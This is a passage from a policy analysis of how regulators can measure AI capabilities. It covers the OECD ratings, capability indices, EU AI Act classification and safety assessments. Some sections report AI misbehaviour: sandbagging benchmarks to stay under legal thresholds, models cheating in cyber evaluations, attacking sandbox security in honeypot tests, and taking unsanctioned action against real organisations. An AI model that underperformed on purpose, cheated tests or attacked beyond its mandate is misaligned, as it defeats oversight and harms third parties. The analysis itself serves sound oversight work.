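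The rating rule also needs to be clearer before a second edition. The *Overview* requires a system to have "most aspects" of the abilities described at a level, but OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. Language models were on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, and received a 3 because they met most of the description. A later panel that applied the stricter wording could lower the rating to 2 even if the models had improved.

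The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, with ratings for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Early that year, *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission discussion platform Futurium, listed keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for the year. In July the OECD was still promising a full version once it had a procedure for updates.

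No revised ratings seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OECD listings of AI publications up to 17 November include no new edition, but they are weak evidence because they also omit a May paper that builds on the indicators. The project's home page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, did present that paper in mid-2026, without any new ratings.

The best score on Epoch's index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, which came out just after the cut-off for the OECD's first ratings. It rose by nearly 25 points in the next 21 months, and the OECD's experts have not yet rated that progress.

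The OECD's levels are broad, so a timely update might still have changed only a few of them. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures. In the one where progress slows, only four of the nine ratings rise by a full level between 2025 and 2030. When ratings change so rarely, officials need to know whether experts have reassessed an unchanged rating.

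Newer work also uses old ratings. In the scenario where progress stalls soon after 2025, Hobbs and colleagues give AI in 2030 exactly the ratings of November 2024 and describe this as roughly no change from 2025, so they treat the old ratings as still correct a year later. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the paper from May 2026, uses the indicators to calculate how close "current AI systems" are to the requirements of different occupations. If it relies on the published ratings, it is using ratings of AI as it was 18 months earlier.

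A yearly update would be an improvement but may still be too slow. The International AI Safety Report began to publish shorter updates between its annual editions, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains in Transformer. When the first edition came out, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By the first update, millions of people used them every day. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. The OECD has planned a monthly survey of experts, which could fill the gaps between full ratings. It also wants to begin developing new tests in 2027 for levels that existing ones do not cover.

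### What each series is good for

| Series | What it measures | How its keepers maintain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall performance on many benchmarks | Add new benchmarks and models to one statistical scale | One number, in units without an outside meaning |
| METR time horizons | Length of tasks completed half the time | Add models, revise the tasks and correct the calculations | Unreliable above 16 hours |
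| OECD ratings | Nine human abilities, for the best AI of any kind | Expert panels review the evidence | No revision since November 2024 |

The index and METR's hours are currently the better evidence for a regulator deciding whether AI has changed enough to reopen a rule, and they are more convincing together. The index can keep tracking progress after METR runs out of sufficiently hard tasks, and METR's hours give a rise in the index some practical meaning. Neither can show *which* ability has improved. The OECD's scales could, but they have ratings for only one date, so they cannot yet show change.

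### No profile series yet

No one appears to have published a series of cognitive profiles that measures the same abilities at regular intervals on a comparable scale. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest by scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they scored both models in a single exercise, so their results do not show whether scores would remain comparable if the items or testers changed.

ADeLe has fixed scales, which are the hardest part of a long series to get right. But Prunty and colleagues' profiles use different rubrics and items, so their scores can't be added to the series that Zhou and colleagues began. Running several of the 15 older models on the newer battery could link the two sets of scores, at least for abilities that both sets of rubrics define similarly.

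DeepMind's protocol offers another way to link two test batteries, because the same people can take both. This method doesn't depend on companies keeping older AI systems in service. The link would fail for systems that outperform everyone in the sample, which are the systems officials most want to track.

### A maintenance routine

A regulator that wants its own series has to plan for the tests to change from the start. It could do so in four steps:

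1. **Keep anchor systems available.** Choose about six systems that range from weak to strong, and store each with its harness and settings. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are best for this because the provider cannot alter or retire them. Since a stored model learns nothing new, its score on an unchanged battery should stay the same apart from chance. If it moves, something in the test has changed. The strongest systems are often available only through their provider, so the regulator will need an agreement to keep at least one of those running. In the worked example, six anchors instead of three would cut the margin on the conversion from 0.25 to about 0.1.

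2. **Let the batteries overlap.** Introduce the new battery while the old one can still separate the best systems, and give both to all the anchors and the newest system. Once every leading system gets nearly everything right on the old battery, it's too late to link the two at the top. A sensible warning sign would be the first system to pass more than 80% of the hardest items.

3. **Rescore old results after every change.** If evaluators discover that 8 of 100 items are faulty, they should remove those items from every system's record, including systems tested years ago. This needs only the saved answers, so nobody has to run the old systems again. A new grader has to mark the old answers too. If the evaluators correct only the latest results, the correction will look like progress or decline.

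4. **Keep a dated log of revisions.** Each entry should give the date, the reason, the scores that moved and the size of the change, and earlier editions should remain available. An official who wrote in February 2026 that Opus 4.5 had a horizon above five hours was quoting METR correctly, although the March correction may have put the figure nearer four. Anyone who reviews that official's decision later needs to see which value was current on the day.

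How often to measure depends on how fast capabilities are changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that one version of METR's horizon, which requires success on 80% of tasks, was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it grows about sevenfold between annual tests. A small office could run the full battery once a year and a shorter one every quarter that covers only the abilities closest to a regulatory trigger. It should also test any major new model when it comes out, because a single release can change the results more than the three months before it did.

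## Using a profile to classify a model under the law

A legal classification is a yes or a no, but a profile consists of several scores, so a regulator needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. The choice of rule can determine which companies have legal duties. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues tried several rules on 15 language models to see which would count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act. The researchers used these models, which are now old, only as an illustration, and they left the choice of cut-off to the authorities. Neither their study nor its companion on high-impact capabilities represents the European Commission's position.

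### Turning several scores into a decision

Burden and colleagues first exclude any model that can't take instructions for a variety of tasks. They score the others on four abilities: attention, comprehension, learning and abstraction, and reasoning. A regulator could then compare the model's average with a cut-off, using one of three averages:

- **Arithmetic mean:** add the four scores and divide by four. A strong ability can make up for a weak one.
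- **Geometric mean:** multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. A weak ability counts for more.
- **Harmonic mean:** divide four by the sum of 1/score for each ability. A weak ability counts for more still.

The alternative is to set a threshold for each ability and count how many the model meets. The table applies both kinds of rule to three invented systems.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Abilities at 4.0 or above |
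|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.25 | 3.98 | 3.64 | 3 |
| L | 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 2.5 | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3 |
| M | 6, 6, 3.5, 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.58 | 4.42 | 2 |

With a cut-off of 4.0, K qualifies on the arithmetic mean but not on the other two averages. L fails on every average but qualifies if meeting the cut-off on three of the four abilities is enough, which Burden and colleagues suggest as one possible rule. M passes on every average but fails the three-out-of-four rule.

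Counting is closer to the wording of the Act, which refers to competence in "a wide range of distinct tasks". M's excellent scores in two abilities don't widen its range. The geometric and harmonic means are zero whenever any single score is zero. GPT-5 earned no points for storing new memories under the ten-part AGI definition, so a regulator who added that ability and used either mean would conclude that GPT-5 was not general-purpose.

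### What the rules do to real models

The table shows the eight models that averaged above 3. The other seven scored between 0.57 and 2.85.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Qualifies at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | Yes |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | Yes |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | Yes |
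| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | No |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | No |

Burden and colleagues plotted the results for cut-offs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and the three averages classify all 15 models the same way at every cut-off. They therefore consider the arithmetic mean, the simplest of the three, a reasonable choice. But the averages agree only because each model is about equally good at all four chosen abilities. A list that included planning or memory might well produce more profiles like K's.

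The cut-off matters much more. At 3.0 or 3.5, all eight models in the table qualify. At 4.0, four do, and at 4.5 only o1 does.

The result at 4.0 is hard to defend. A distilled model is a small model trained on the answers of a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 qualifies, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in 2024, does not. The study's text lists GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at 4.0, although its own table puts GPT-4o below 4.0 on all three averages.

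Lowering the cut-off to 3.8 would include GPT-4o but still exclude Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. A cut-off of 3.7 would include both, and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model would miss it by 0.02. Counting how many abilities reach the original cut-off, instead of averaging their scores, might also include GPT-4o. For example, a model with scores of 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 3.3 has the same 3.90 average as GPT-4o but would pass a rule requiring three of the four abilities to reach the cut-off.

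The likely cause is the choice of the four abilities, which include reasoning but not knowledge. Training can improve reasoning even in a small model, while knowledge depends mostly on size. A distilled model's scores therefore reflect its strength in reasoning but not its main weakness, which is knowledge.

Estimates of training compute make the result look even stranger. *Compute-intensive models*, a public database, gives a speculative figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimates about the same for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. If these figures are right, both models exceed the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. But the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a capability cut-off of 4.0 would exempt both models from those duties and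 the basic ones.

### Measurement error near the cut-off

The published averages have no margins of error. Suppose that each has a standard error of 0.15, and that errors follow a bell curve. A model with a true score of 3.90 is 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 standard errors below the cut-off of 4.0, so it has about a 25% chance of scoring above it. The chance of scoring on the wrong side of the cut-off is 19% for a model with a true score of 4.13, and only 4% for one with a true score of 3.73.

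Counting abilities makes this worse for a balanced model. If the errors in the four ability scores are independent and each has a standard error of 0.30, their average has a standard error of 0.15. A model with a true score of 4.1 in every ability would fail a cut-off on the average 25% of the time, but would fail the three-out-of-four rule 47% of the time. The counting rule ignores how close each score is to the cut-off, so errors in different abilities can't cancel out as they do in an average.

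Regulators have at least three remedies:

- **A grey zone.** The regulator decides immediately only if the score is below 3.75 or above 4.25, and investigates anything in between. The chance that a model with a true score of 3.90 is immediately classified as general-purpose falls from 25% to 1%. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter model would both be in the zone. The zone has edges too, and Llama 3.1 405B is just outside, but a model that crosses an edge faces more tests rather than a different legal status.
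- **Retesting.** The average of four independent tests has half the standard error, which reduces the 25% to 9%. If half of the error variance comes from faults in the items, and every test reuses those items, the chance falls only to 20%. Retests therefore need new items.
- **A second criterion.** For a model in the grey zone, the regulator could consider training compute, or scores for abilities outside the original four. GPT-4o would easily qualify on compute.

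The regulator should fix the number of retests in advance and use the average of all their scores. If a provider could test a model with a true score of 4.10 five times and submit whichever result it liked, it would have a 77% chance of getting at least one result below 4.0.

Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating any cut-off periodically and suggest publishing the reasons for it. That seems the minimum for a number with legal consequences, especially since their main argument for a cut-off of 4.0 is that it matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose.

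### One overall score for high-impact capabilities

The companion study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), deals with the higher category, models with systemic risk. It replaces the profile with a single number, calculated by principal component analysis. On a chart with one axis for each benchmark and one dot for each model, this method finds the straight line along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its score.

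They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of the MATH collection, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). After adjusting for the different averages and spreads of the benchmarks, they got this formula:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high is classified as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example. Its results of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give a score of 0.98 with rounded weights, but the published score is 0.99 because the researchers used unrounded ones. A regulator would have to publish the unrounded weights, since with the rounded ones GPT-4o falls below the threshold set by its own published score.

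Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold, but only three would have with o1-mini as the reference. The choice of reference model is therefore a policy decision, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the enforcement authority. They add that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic references than GPT-4o.

To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The other models then take GPQA-diamond and MATH, and those that score below 40% on the first and below 45% on the second also need no further tests. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which could include software engineering and machine learning tasks.

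The overall ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the benchmark results, only nine of the 528 pairs of models changed order. But a stable ranking doesn't mean that models close to the threshold are classified reliably. Errors of that size give the overall score a standard deviation of about 0.13, so Mistral Large, only 0.05 below GPT-4o, would have crossed the threshold about 35% of the time.

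Faulty tests distorted the results more than random error did. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer, yet small distilled models trained on its answers beat GPT-4o in the other study. The staged procedure would have hidden the fault, since R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended testing at the first stage. Before accepting a low score, a regulator should check how many answers the model finished.

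In another entry, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3% on the hardest mathematics questions, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled in a few missing results statistically, and this may be one of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and say that a real version must be much more rigorous.

### One score or a profile?

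The first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the benchmark results. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to it, so a plain average of their scores would rank models in nearly the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version like this, which would be much easier to explain to a court.

A single score can hide differences that matter to a regulator. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 1.11, close to GPT-4o's 0.99, but it was 13 percentage points better at mathematics and 8 points worse at programming. An official worried about cyberattacks would want to know about the difference in programming. None of the four benchmarks measures persuasion or long-term planning, so a model could be the best in the world at either and still fall below the threshold.

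The two legal questions probably need different tools. Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of its abilities, which a single score can't show. Ranking models on one scale is a reasonable first way to judge whether a model is among the most advanced. Regulators would still need a profile to find a model that is ordinary overall but exceptionally capable in one dangerous area.

Comparing models with the most advanced ones can also remove a model from the category while it is still dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and accept that some models would drop out as the threshold rises. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in January can still do so in July, even if its competitors have overtaken it. The Commission could keep such a model in the category by designating it individually, if it judged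 the model's impact to be equivalent.

### Scoring low on purpose

Developers normally want high scores, but a legal threshold gives those whose models score near it a reason to want slightly lower ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to lower a score. A developer could train the model to do worse, perhaps only on the benchmark that lowers the total most, or test it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability.

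GPQA-diamond is the easiest target under their formula because it has the largest weight per percentage point. Qwen2.5-72B could have dropped below the GPT-4o threshold by losing 3.6 points on that benchmark alone.

They expect reputation to discourage this, since customers would take low scores as a sign of a poor model. That may deter a large drop in scores, but few customers would notice a drop of 3.6 points. Their other suggestions are stronger. The regulator would specify exactly how to run each test, prohibit training on the test questions, and replace the provider's result with its own if the same method gives it a substantially better one. Hidden test questions would also help, because a developer that can't see the test will find it hard to score just below the threshold.

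Developers can also avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it, but the model then gets less training. A model that underperforms only on the test, by contrast, keeps every ability its customers would pay for.

### The criteria that the Commission adopted

The European Commission chose to classify models by compute. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the 10^23 threshold and require that a model can generate language, images or video. They drew on advice from the pool of experts behind the two studies, but they contain no ability scores, averages or benchmark cut-offs. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it because the models in its list of examples that fell between the two figures came from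 non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider representative of those the Act should cover.

The European Commission gives two reasons for not using capabilities to classify models. General-purpose models have so many abilities and uses that a precise list of what they must be able to do is "not feasible". Many developers, some of them small, also have to work out whether the law applies to them, so the test has to be easy to check. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now, and in a footnote it leaves open the use of benchmarks in future.

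I think compute was the right choice for a first test. A developer can estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10^23, and the estimate could be eight times too high without changing the classification. Capability scores often leave much less room for error, since seven of the 15 models that Burden and colleagues tested were within half a level of the 4.0 cut-off. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also argues that compute is currently the best measure for selecting models that deserve further scrutiny.

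Outsiders can't always easily check how much compute was used to train a model. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so the compute figure depends on the tests it was meant to replace. This is less of a problem for the AI Office, which can demand the records.

A more serious weakness is that distillation can greatly improve a small model without triggering a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and distillation can use far less. A capability test would detect the improvement. Another study in the same collection proposes classifying modified models by how much their behaviour has changed.

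Later legislation has not replaced compute with capability scores. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the regulation amending the Act in July 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems and did not suspend those for general-purpose models. The Commission does not seem to have used its power to change the thresholds for systemic risk either.

Capability still decides the exceptions to the compute test. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer uses 10^24 operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model passes the compute test and generates text, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. That case is clear without a profile. A profile would be more useful when a model was trained with less than 10^23 operations and people disagree about how wide a range of tasks it can do, as with a small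 model that reasons well but knows little.

Providers can also challenge the presumption of systemic risk. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A profile could support that argument, but the provider benefits from low scores, so the Commission should rely on best-effort results from an independent tester and treat untested abilities as unknown. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, including during the dispute.

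## Using a profile in a safety assessment

A model's legal category determines its provider's duties, but a safety assessment has to judge whether one system could cause a particular harm. A sensible assessment has six steps, and the profile comes in at the fourth:

1. **Name the harm.** "Misuse" is too vague to test. "Someone with little training uses the model to break into a hospital's network" is specific enough.
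2. **List the tasks that lead to it.** This is a job for specialists, who should also note which tasks a person or another tool could do instead.
3. **Rate the cognitive demands of each task.** Raters should use the same rubrics and levels as for the test items.
4. **Compare the demands with the system's profile.** The scores should come from best-effort tests, and untested abilities count as unknown.
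5. **Test the system directly,** unless the comparison rules the harm out.
6. **Assess propensities and safeguards.** A system may rarely use a dangerous ability, or something may stop it or its user.

### When a low score rules out a harm

The fourth step will seldom be conclusive for deliberate misuse. Suppose a task demands planning at level 4.5 and the system scores 2.5. On the item response curve with a slope of 1, the system still has a 12% chance of success. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

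A long chain of tasks offers more protection only if the attacker has to complete it in one attempt. With five such tasks in a row, the chance of completing all of them without a failure is about one in 40,000. If the attacker can check each result and repeat a failed task up to 20 times, the chance rises to 66%. The specialists who list the tasks should therefore record which ones an attacker could retry.

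Other software can also make up for a model's weakness. Prunty and colleagues give the example of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of view, which a separate program can supply by keeping track of those things. They also point out that demand ratings describe how people do a task. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while AI systems often succeed at coding by matching patterns. A system might therefore manage a task even when the ratings suggest it would fail.

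In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for "inability" arguments, the part of a safety case that claims a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A profile could strengthen such an argument by helping explain why a system failed a test. If a system fails a simulated attack and its profile puts its planning two levels below what the attack demands, the two results support each other. If the profile suggests that the system should have passed, the testers may have set the test up badly, or the system may have held back. Too little computing power could also explain the failure, since AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more.

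Direct tests carry their own risks. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers could use a profile beforehand to decide how strictly to isolate a system, although low scores would not justify relaxing precautions.

### An agent that plans well but misses its own errors

When the risk is an accident, a weakness can be as dangerous as a strength. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to schedule operations, and the harm to avoid is a dangerous delay caused by an unnoticed mistake. The job requires planning at level 2.5 and error monitoring at level 3. Burnell and colleagues list error monitoring under metacognition and define it as the ability to notice when errors are made.

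The table compares two invented agents, using the same curve as before. It assumes that each faulty schedule contains one error, and that an agent either corrects each error it notices or passes it to staff.

| | Job's demand | Agent N | Agent P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Error monitoring | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Faulty schedules per 1,000 | | 119 | 269 |
| Errors the agent notices | | 32 | 237 |
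| Errors the agent misses | | 87 | 32 |

N is a much better planner, but it leaves nearly three times as many errors for someone else to find. Its planning skill may make this worse, because staff who see good schedules every week will probably check fewer of them, and the hospital may eventually let N change bookings without approval.

The profile also suggests pairing N with a separate checker. If the checker catches 80% of the errors that N misses, only about 17 remain, fewer than P leaves on its own. The hospital should still test this on old bookings with planted errors before relying on it. Burnell and colleagues list error correction as a separate ability from noticing errors. An agent that notices a clash but can't repair the schedule needs a way to hand the problem over.

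### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published an attempt to match profiles to real work. They profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on the eight capabilities left after merging the study's scales. They also asked 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehousing to programming, what their work requires. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their work and, for each one, designed a "robot helper" by choosing five of the study's original 18 capabilities and dividing 100 points among them.

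The points measure how important a capability is, not how much of it the activity demands. Two people might both give planning 40 points, although one arranges meetings and the other plans factory closures. The study can therefore rank systems for an activity, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough. Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate the demands directly but considered this impractical for a whole organisation. A regulator concerned with one harm has a much shorter list of tasks and could probably rate their demands.

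To get a system's suitability for an activity, they average its capability levels, weighted by the employees' points. Suppose employees gave planning 80 points and error monitoring 20:

suitability of N = 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.0

suitability of P = 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 3.8

N comes out ahead despite its missed errors. This could easily happen in practice, because employees seldom chose metacognition. Prunty and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of using it. Metacognition also shares a row with working memory, cognitive flexibility and pattern recognition among the eight merged capabilities, so a system's strength in those could mask a poor ability to judge itself.

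All six systems had profiles of a similar shape. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, reasoning about causes and objects, and object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The employees had given similar weights to most activities, so the ranking was unlikely to change much between them. Anyone using the study to choose between these systems would probably have made the same choice from a single overall score. The study was more useful for deciding where to try AI first, with research, administration and data analysis ranked highest.

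The OECD's exposure measure makes a similar comparison for whole occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the total gap between AI's abilities and the work's requirements is smallest for office and administrative support. Scheduling belongs to that group, but a small total gap can include a large gap in one ability, as it does in N's profile. The OECD says the measure does not predict automation or job losses.

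Prunty and colleagues have so far checked their method only on 20 simulated agents with known capabilities. They generated test results for each agent and tried to work out its capabilities from them. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, and the method correctly ranked 90% of pairs of agents by suitability. But the simulation relied on the same assumptions as the method, so it could not test whether those assumptions hold for real systems. The researchers have not yet checked the demand levels against human performance, or the suitability scores against how systems do in actual jobs.

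The overall level of each profile also depends on which other systems are in the analysis. Adding or removing one system can shift the profiles of the rest, so a regulator should not use these scores to write a fixed limit, such as "planning above 4", into a rule.

The study doesn't cover severe harms, and it didn't test whether a profile predicts the result of a dangerous-capability test. Neither did Zhou and colleagues, who predicted answers to benchmark questions. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. A regulator could commission a fairly cheap check by having models that have already been through cyber or biology tests profiled, to see whether the profiles predict those results better than a general index does.

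### How developers judge severe risk

For the most serious harms, developers rely on direct tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023, covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
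- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Both conditions are the kind of concrete event that Sarma and colleagues recommend as a trigger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test and discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it also found unknown flaws and built working attacks.

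In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after several weeks of delaying parts of Astra's development and release, it concluded that the model had reached that level. Taking precautions before confirming the danger is the right order for a safety assessment, because a developer that waits for proof has no added protection in place while the model may already be dangerous.

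A profile could not have provided evidence this strong. Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests as a complement to direct trials, useful for explaining failures and guiding improvements. The weakness of OpenAI's process is that the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" also give it wide latitude in interpreting the threshold.

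Direct tests are harder to complete in biology than in cybersecurity, because testers can't let a user build a pathogen to see whether the model's advice was good. They have to use substitutes. In October, for example, AISI reported on whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. A profile might therefore add more to an assessment in biology than in cybersecurity.

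Anthropic has a framework called the AI Safety Levels. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) describes its measures to prevent models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, particularly biological ones. He also notes that developers' frameworks lack common standards. A regulator therefore can't assume that one company's highest level means the same as another's.

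### What a system tends to do

Astra's abilities could lead to harm if a malicious person used them or if the model used them without authorisation. The second risk depends heavily on propensities, which Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out of their profiles but consider critical for decisions about deployment. Their examples include a system's willingness to take risks, how well it is aligned with human values, and how it usually solves problems and deals with people.

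OpenAI and the UK's AISI reached different conclusions about Astra's propensities. In OpenAI's "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to break the rules, GPT-5.6 Sol was given very hard cyber tasks and tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. At the end of September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, and adds that OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally help to block such activity, were off for Astra.

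Chance is an unlikely explanation. If Astra also had a 29% chance of misbehaving in each of OpenAI's tests, the probability of seeing no cases in 20 tests would be only about one in 1,000. It is more likely that the model behaves differently in different situations. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The institute's result, less than three weeks later, illustrates this.

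The two rates reflect ability as well as propensity, because they count completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. This would produce roughly the published rates, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. Testers should report attempts and completions separately, because attempts are better evidence of propensity and the share that succeed is evidence of ability.

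Regulators can't infer a propensity from an ability score either. According to The Decoder, AISI measured how often models cheated in its cyber evaluations, with these results for four of them:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The institute found no clear link between greater capability and more frequent cheating, and attributed much of the difference in cheating between models to how developers had trained them. A new version could therefore have almost the same cognitive profile as the old one yet behave quite differently.

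Burnell and colleagues also exclude speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks. But a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to brake, and the hospital's agent has to notice a clash before the patient arrives.

### The dual-trigger proposal

Vanschoren proposes a way for the EU to consider both ability and propensity when deciding which models have systemic risk. His study, from the same Joint Research Centre collection as the two on classification, draws on the third draft of the Code of Practice. A model's score on capability benchmarks could trigger the classification, as could its score on safety benchmarks, which he calls a "propensity filter". The filter could identify a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually willing to help with an attack.

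Safety tests can be expensive, so he suggests two tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers every general-purpose model. Each takes a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with tests for manipulation and loss of control that might include simulated conversations with users. A model below the capability threshold with no red flags would generally need no further safety benchmarks, unless its developer designed it for a highly sensitive field or someone uses it in one.
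- **Tier 2** covers models above the threshold and those meant for high-risk uses. They take more demanding tests for particular harms, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

Tiered assessment is a reasonable way to save effort, but the first tier's red flags cover manipulation and loss of control, not cyberattacks or biology. A developer could train a small model on a larger one's answers about computer security and sell it as an ordinary coding assistant. The model might stay below the general threshold and show no red flags. A profile with separate scores for reasoning and specialist knowledge might detect the risk, but a short cyber test would be better.

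The proposal also doesn't specify whether a model must set off both triggers or only one. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber ability Critical but saw no attempts to break the rules in the honeypot tests, so Astra would be in the systemic-risk category if either trigger is enough, but not if both are required. On a plain reading, the AI Act supports requiring only one, because high-impact capabilities are enough for classification under Article 51. Safety benchmarks could therefore add models to the category but not remove them.

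The greater difficulty is that safety benchmarks are not ready. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets and observes that many cover only narrow topics and many include questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Tests for manipulation are at an early stage. In one, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money, but the result may reveal little about the first AI's effect on people. Vanschoren also wants experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour, because a fixed set of questions can't cover every danger.

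Some of the benchmarks he lists do not measure propensity. His example for loss of control, METR's time horizon, measures ability. Other safety tests, such as the bias benchmark BBQ, partly track general capability. If the second trigger consists largely of tests like these, it will often repeat the first. A regulator that adopts the proposal should base the second trigger only on tests that measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do.

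### Testing the safeguards

A capable system with a bad tendency may still be acceptable if something reliably stops it from acting on that tendency. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other layers, including classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

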